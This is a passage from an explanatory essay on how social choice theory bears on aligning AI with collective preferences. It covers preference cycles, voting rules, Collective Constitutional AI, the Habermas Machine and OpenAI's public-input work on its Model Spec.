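Suppose 91 of 100 people value response A at 0.02 and B at 0, the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1, and β is 10. Each of the 91 chooses A about 55 per cent of the time, while the nine almost always choose B. Response A wins just over half the comparisons, so both standard training and the Nash game select it if there is no penalty. But A's average utility is 0.018, while B's is 0.09, almost five times as much.

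The example comes close to a general limit. If each user makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least about β/2, which is 5 when β is 10.

| Method | No limit on changes to the language model | Changes limited by a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward-model training | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound |
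| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The unbounded case arises when the developer's choice of one response in a pair depends on the other. These results are worst cases, so they do not show that standard training usually does much worse. They also assume that average utility is the goal, which someone who cares more about equality might reject.

Asking each person for more comparisons can help. Halpern and colleagues explain that when each person gives only one answer, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one evenly divided between strong and opposite preferences. Under some assumptions, two answers from each person are enough to tell these populations apart.

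### Inconsistency in actual data

A cycle in preference data can come from disagreement between people whose own rankings are consistent, from one person or AI system that answers inconsistently, or from chance. Chance can produce many cycles when each pair has few answers. Suppose three responses are equally good and a different person judges each pair. The results are like three coin tosses, and two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Even if 90 per cent of people agreed with a common ranking on every pair, 9 per cent of such sets would be cyclic. More answers per pair would remove these cycles, but would not remove a cycle like Condorcet's, which comes from disagreement between people with consistent rankings.

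To find majority cycles among annotators, researchers need many people to judge all three pairs in a set of three responses. Training data rarely allow this because they contain few of the possible comparisons and come from a small sample of people. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) hypothesizes that human preferences combine a general ranking by quality with a cyclic part that arises from trade-offs over qualities such as brevity and style.

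There is better evidence that individual annotators are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how often the same person's scores for similar responses to similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. For the median annotator, this happened in more than half of such pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts. None of them is a cycle, because a cycle requires at least three options.

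Developers also use language models as judges. *ELSPR* (2025) cites studies in which even GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, made significantly intransitive choices. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested judges from Meta's Llama 3 family and counted every case where the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. This count can include cases where the judge had no preference between A and C, as well as cycles, where it preferred C to A.

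A simple count also treats a judge that chooses A over C 49 per cent of the time the same as one that never does. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore adds a measure of how far each set of choices departs from transitivity.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a mixture of several rankings predicts a language model's choices better than a single ranking with random noise, which is what researchers usually assume. Noise could not explain the choices of any model it examined, and neither could differences in the prompt, the order of the options or their labels.

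A single model could therefore reproduce the hundred-voter cycle if it followed the ranking x, y, z in 40 per cent of its answers, and z, x, y and y, z, x in 30 per cent each. But the paper's test is stricter than a search for cycles. If a model chooses x over y and y over z 70 per cent of the time each, it must also choose x over z at least 70 per cent of the time to pass. A model that chose x over z only 60 per cent of the time would fail, even though its preferences formed no cycle.

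Some developers treat cycles as mistakes in the data. *ELSPR* removes intransitive judgments before training an AI judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model developer corrects labels, or gives them less weight, when they create cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. Treating cycles as mistakes is sensible if they result from carelessness or chance. But the developer also finds that intransitivity is more common on subjective and controversial questions, where people are most likely to disagree sincerely. On those questions, a correction may remove a real majority from the data.

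### Methods in use

Gölz and colleagues described reinforcement learning from human feedback as the dominant approach in 2025, and Halpern and colleagues still treated it as standard in June 2026. A common variant, *direct preference optimisation*, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Gölz and colleagues show that, in their analysis, this variant is equivalent to the standard method and so has the same distortion.

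Research on Nash learning and maximal lotteries is growing, but there is no comparable record of their use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists both among the alternatives to a single reward model and describes some of this work as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". Liu and colleagues urge commercial developers to explore methods without reward models. These surveys cover the field, so they do not show how any particular company trained its latest model.

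## Proposals for a collective preference that an AI could follow

To make an AI system follow a population's preferences, a developer has to ask people what they want, combine their answers and train the system on the result. Recent proposals collect rankings of responses, votes on general principles, or written opinions. They also differ in how they handle conflicting majorities, and several leave the decision to the AI or its developer.

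### Votes as a step in training

The broadest proposal came out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose a voting rule deliberately, because standard training already combines people's preferences in a way that is hard to inspect. This is a position paper, with no participants and no experiment. It describes several points at which a vote could enter:

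- A jury ranks the possible responses to each prompt, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking.
- A model predicts how people with different characteristics would rate each response, and a formula combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample into one score.
- When a user asks a question, the system writes many candidate responses, predicts how a representative sample would rate them, and returns the winner of this simulated vote.

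Conitzer and colleagues leave the choice of rule open. One of their own examples, with 23 voters, shows how much depends on it.

| 4 voters | 4 voters | 9 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and then elects A. Ranked pairs discards A's win over B, the narrowest of the three, and elects B. So each option wins under one of the three rules. A two-thirds requirement would not produce a winner, because it takes 16 of the 23 votes and no option gets more than 15.

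If the developer uses ranked pairs, the reward model learns the ranking B, C, A, which ordinary scores can represent. The cycle is then missing from the training data, and nobody examining the reward model could tell that a majority preferred A to B.

Conitzer and colleagues recommend looking for a rule whose result isn't distorted by adding clones, meaning near-identical options. The Borda count does badly on this test, and therefore so does standard training.

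*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a way to build a voting rule into training. The developer designs the error that training minimises so that it approximates a chosen rule, such as Kemeny's or Copeland's, the latter of which counts pairwise victories much as Llull did. Such methods still seem unusual, since *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback rarely uses mechanisms from social choice theory.

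### A constitution from public votes

In *constitutional AI*, the developer gives a language model a written list of principles, called a constitution, which the model uses to revise and compare responses during training. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up a constitution from public votes.

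The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, in this case about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant entries.

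Software then divided the participants into two groups whose members voted similarly. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the score was 0.72.

That statement would have just missed the cutoff of 0.723. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring statements until they had the same number, so the cutoff was not based on a view about how much agreement is enough.

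*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule. The formula is stricter, because a statement needs at least 72.3 per cent support in each group, regardless of the groups' sizes. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. If a minority makes up 10 per cent of each group and rejects a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still passes with a score of 0.81.

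The participants never chose between two principles, so their votes contain no majority preferences that could form a cycle. A similar problem would arise if the public approved principles that an AI can't follow together. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address conflicts between principles and left the trade-offs to the model. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* adds that the process has no formal guarantees.

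### Principles that win separately but conflict

Suppose 300 people vote on three principles for a chatbot that answers questions about medicine: it should give every user the same information, it should tell adults which doses are dangerous, and it should not tell children this.

| Voters | Same information for all | Tell adults | Don't tell children | Policy these voters want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
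| 100 | Yes | Yes | No | Tell everyone |
| 100 | Yes | No | Yes | Tell nobody |
| 100 | No | Yes | Yes | Tell adults only |
| Total in favour | 200 | 200 | 200 | |

Each voter's views are consistent, and any two of the principles are compatible. But the chatbot can't follow all three, even though two thirds of the voters support each one.

The same thing can happen with any number of principles. Suppose k principles conflict together, but any k − 1 of them are compatible. Every consistent voter rejects at least one, so by the same counting argument as for a cycle of k options, the principles can't all have more than (k − 1)/k support. They can all have exactly that much if the voters divide into k equal groups and each group rejects a different principle.

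Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, prove the general result. A *quota rule* accepts each proposition if enough people accept it. Let z be the size of the largest set of propositions that conflict only when taken all together. A uniform threshold of m votes out of n then guarantees a consistent result if and only if

m > n − n/z.

The earlier bound for options follows as a special case, because "x is better than y" is also a proposition, and a cycle of k options is a set of k such propositions that can't all be true together, though any k − 1 of them can.

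The thresholds may also differ, but for k conflicting principles they must add up to more than n(k − 1). The chatbot's three thresholds must therefore total more than 600, so one principle could need only 151 votes if the other two needed 225 each.

We can apply the same reasoning to the public constitution. If a principle passes, the shares of the two groups that don't support it add up to at most 30 percentage points. The maximum occurs when just under 15 per cent of each group withholds support. If a set of principles can't all hold, each group's shares must total at least 100 points across the set, so the two groups need 200. Six such principles provide at most 180 points, so they can't all pass. Seven can, because if one seventh of each group withholds support from each principle, every score is (6/7)², or about 0.73.

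So a conflict among six or fewer principles could arise only if some participants approved principles that clash. People can easily do this when the principles are vague and each person sees only some of them. They might agree that an AI should be as helpful as possible and that it should avoid harm, and notice a conflict only when they see a particular request. The votes in this exercise were not very divided, with the two sides 75 percentage points apart on the median statement, but broad support for each principle doesn't show that the principles are compatible.

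A group could avoid contradictions by adopting principles one at a time and rejecting any that conflict with those already adopted. In the medicine example, if the first two votes are on equal information and telling adults, both pass. The chatbot must then tell children too, so the group rejects the last principle without a vote, despite its 200 supporters. Starting with a different pair leads to telling nobody or telling adults only. Dietrich and List prove that different orders can lead to contradictory results whenever the threshold is too low to guarantee consistency by itself.

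Even a consistent set of principles can commit the AI to something most people oppose. Suppose a principle needs 201 of 300 votes to pass, and 102 people want to tell everyone, 99 want to tell nobody and 99 want to tell adults only. Equal information and telling adults both pass with 201 votes, while protecting children fails with 198. A chatbot that follows the two adopted principles gives children the information, against the wishes of 198 people. This resembles an intransitive preference because the group accepts two propositions but not what follows from them. Dietrich and List show that, when three or more propositions can conflict in this way, no uniform threshold short of unanimity rules out this failure.

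Condorcet's paradox can arise even without disagreement between people. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that ethical principles could act as voters and rank an AI's possible responses. But if honesty ranks three responses A, B, C, kindness ranks them B, C, A and brevity ranks them C, A, B, then a majority of the principles ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* raises the question of "whose principles, which conflicts, and what tie-breakers?" for any constitution. In constitutional AI as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, the training process repeatedly picks a principle and has the model revise its response to fit. A separate model then uses some of the principles to compare responses. The outcome of a conflict between principles therefore depends partly on which ones the process happens to pick and how the models interpret them. A model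 may also fail to follow a principle it was trained on, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows any specific principle in its constitution.

### Statements that a group can endorse

Another approach is to look for a text that people with different views can all support. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for this purpose at Google DeepMind, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The system mediates between people, but a developer could use the same procedure to write instructions for an AI.

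The experiments involved 5,734 adults living in Britain, usually in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a voting rule and showed people only the winning drafts.

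The members ranked these drafts themselves, and the same rule picked a winner. They wrote criticisms of the winning draft, the system produced revised statements, and they ranked those as well. Finally, each member chose between the winners of the two rounds.

The Habermas Machine uses Schulze's voting rule. According to *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer, the researchers chose this rule because clones don't affect it and it resists strategic voting, and participants ranked four statements at a time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay on the system, gives 32 as an example of the number of drafts in a simulated election.

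Schulze's rule works whether or not majorities cycle, so the system needs neither a check for cycles nor a supermajority threshold. Cycles may well arise, because in the probability models they become much more common as the number of options grows, even with only a few voters. A four-fifths requirement would not rule out cycles among the 32 drafts, since five of them could each beat the next, and the fifth beat the first, by four votes to one. It would rule out cycles among the four statements that the members rank themselves.

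Small groups also produce many ties. Arora, Eppstein and Huynh explain in *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* that Schulze's rule has a single winner if all the margins of victory are different, but otherwise may need a tie-break. When five people rank every statement without ties, the only possible margins are one, three and five votes. Four statements make six pairs, so some margins must be equal.

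In three large sets of experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They also preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The statements were therefore popular, but each comparison involved only two texts. People never compared the revised winner with the statements that lost in the first round, and one of those might have beaten it.

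### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares that document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

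Researchers and AI models drafted possible changes to the document where it differed from the participants' preferences. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, considering safety policy, practical limits and the participants' preferences. The company does not state a voting rule or threshold for these decisions, and does not report looking for cycles. It leaves disagreement among the participants to future research.

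An average of 80 per cent agreement is possible even with cycles on some prompts. If people divide equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the Model Spec implies ABC, they agree with it on 56 per cent of pairs. If a fifth of all prompts had a cycle like this, 86 per cent agreement on the others would still bring the average to 80. The largest gaps were in fact concentrated on a few subjects, including political and sexual content.

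Unlike the votes on Polis, these rankings could reveal a cycle. OpenAI has published the data, so other researchers could look for cycles wherever enough people ranked the same four responses. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company is investing in.

### Why a supermajority gives little protection

Having the AI act only on preferences that a large majority shares does not always avoid these problems, because those preferences can still form a cycle. With k options, a threshold rules out cycles only if it is above (k − 1)/k. An AI that writes text has an enormous number of options. With just 10,000 possible replies, the threshold has to exceed 99.99 per cent, which in a panel of 1,000 people means all of them.

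Unanimity on that scale almost never happens. If each person independently has a 99 per cent chance of preferring one reply to another, the chance that 1,000 people all prefer it is about 1 in 23,000. Nearly every pair of replies is then undecided, and the AI follows its developer's default. If the default is to refuse a certain kind of request, one objector can keep it in place even when the other 999 people want an answer.

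A legislature can fall back on existing law, and the case for protecting the status quo may apply to that law. A new AI system has no such history, and its developer chose its default behaviour, perhaps without consulting anyone.

The bound covers the worst case, and real preferences may be much less prone to cycles. If people's views form a single cluster, for example, a 64 per cent majority may be enough to prevent cycles. The developer would need evidence of such a cluster, and a single cluster is least likely on the subjects that divide people most.

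Shortening the list of options also helps. If people choose only between a full answer, an answer with a warning and a refusal, any threshold above two thirds rules out cycles. But the developer who writes the list then has some of the power of an agenda setter, because they decide which compromises people can vote for. The AI also still has to choose the exact words.

A high threshold also gives weak protection when an AI makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a developer updates a system whenever 90 per cent of a panel prefers the new version. As in the earlier example with ten voters, ten such updates could produce a version that everyone on the panel likes less than the original.

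### What "stable" can mean

People who want an AI to follow a stable collective preference may mean a choice that no other option beats, one that doesn't depend on the order in which people consider the options, or one that stays the same when new options or voters arrive. A procedure can secure one of these without the others.

| Procedure | No option beats the choice | Order makes no difference | Survives new options or voters |
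|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Unknown, since nobody compared principles | Yes, once people have voted | No |
| Habermas Machine | Yes within a vote, unless majorities cycle | Yes within a vote, not between rounds | Only copies of existing options |
| OpenAI's public input | Unknown | No fixed rule | No fixed rule |
| Unanimity with a default | Yes | No | New voters, but not new options |

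The proposal by Conitzer and colleagues is missing from the table because its properties would depend on the rule that a developer chose.

In the public constitution, a popular new statement can push out the least popular one, because the number of ideas is fixed. New participants can also change how the software divides people into groups, and that changes the scores.

Under unanimity, no available option can defeat the final choice, but that choice may depend on the order in which options are considered. Suppose everyone prefers both x and y to the default, but people disagree about which is better. Whichever is considered first replaces the default, and the other can't replace it. Adding voters can't overturn the result, since it can only make unanimity harder to reach, but a new option can replace the final choice if everyone prefers it.

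In that case we would want the AI to change its behaviour, so its choice should not always stay the same when new options are added. No rule that follows the majority on each pair can guarantee this anyway. In a cycle of three, whichever option wins would lose if the option it beats dropped out.

### Acceptable choices instead of a full ranking

These difficulties matter less if an AI doesn't need a complete collective ranking. It only needs one answer that enough people can accept, so it never has to know which of two bad answers the public considers worse. Conitzer and colleagues point out that some social choice methods return just a set of options worth choosing.

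Suppose the 300 voters in the medicine example say which policies they could accept, instead of voting on principles. The people who want to tell everyone and the people who want to tell nobody might all accept telling adults only. All 300 voters would then accept that policy, even though it breaks the principle of equal information that 200 of them approved. Approval totals also can't form a cycle, because each policy has a single number.

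This is a good reply to the claim that cycles make it impossible for an AI to serve a population, but it is weaker support for the claim that the AI does what the population wants. If 100 people accept both x and z, and 60 of them prefer z to x, an AI that always produces x is acceptable to everyone but overrules a majority. When several policies are acceptable, or none is, the outcome again depends on the developer's default.

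People may also understate what they can accept. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people whose honest ratings of a response are 3, 6 and 6, with an average of 5. The first can pull the average down to 4 by reporting 0. If the system uses the median instead, the result stays at 6, so the first person gains nothing by exaggerating.

Research on this question is at an early stage. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) takes a social choice approach to collective consent. The paper is part of a project, funded by the British research agency ARIA, on people's safety preferences for AI.

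An AI could also avoid choosing for everyone. It could list several typical answers, or developers could build different systems for groups that want different things. OpenAI already offers some personalisation and suggests that future work could define more than one set of defaults. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who split up and go to different restaurants. They add that it doesn't suit every case. A national government may need one system for all its citizens, and separate systems with different goals could conflict.
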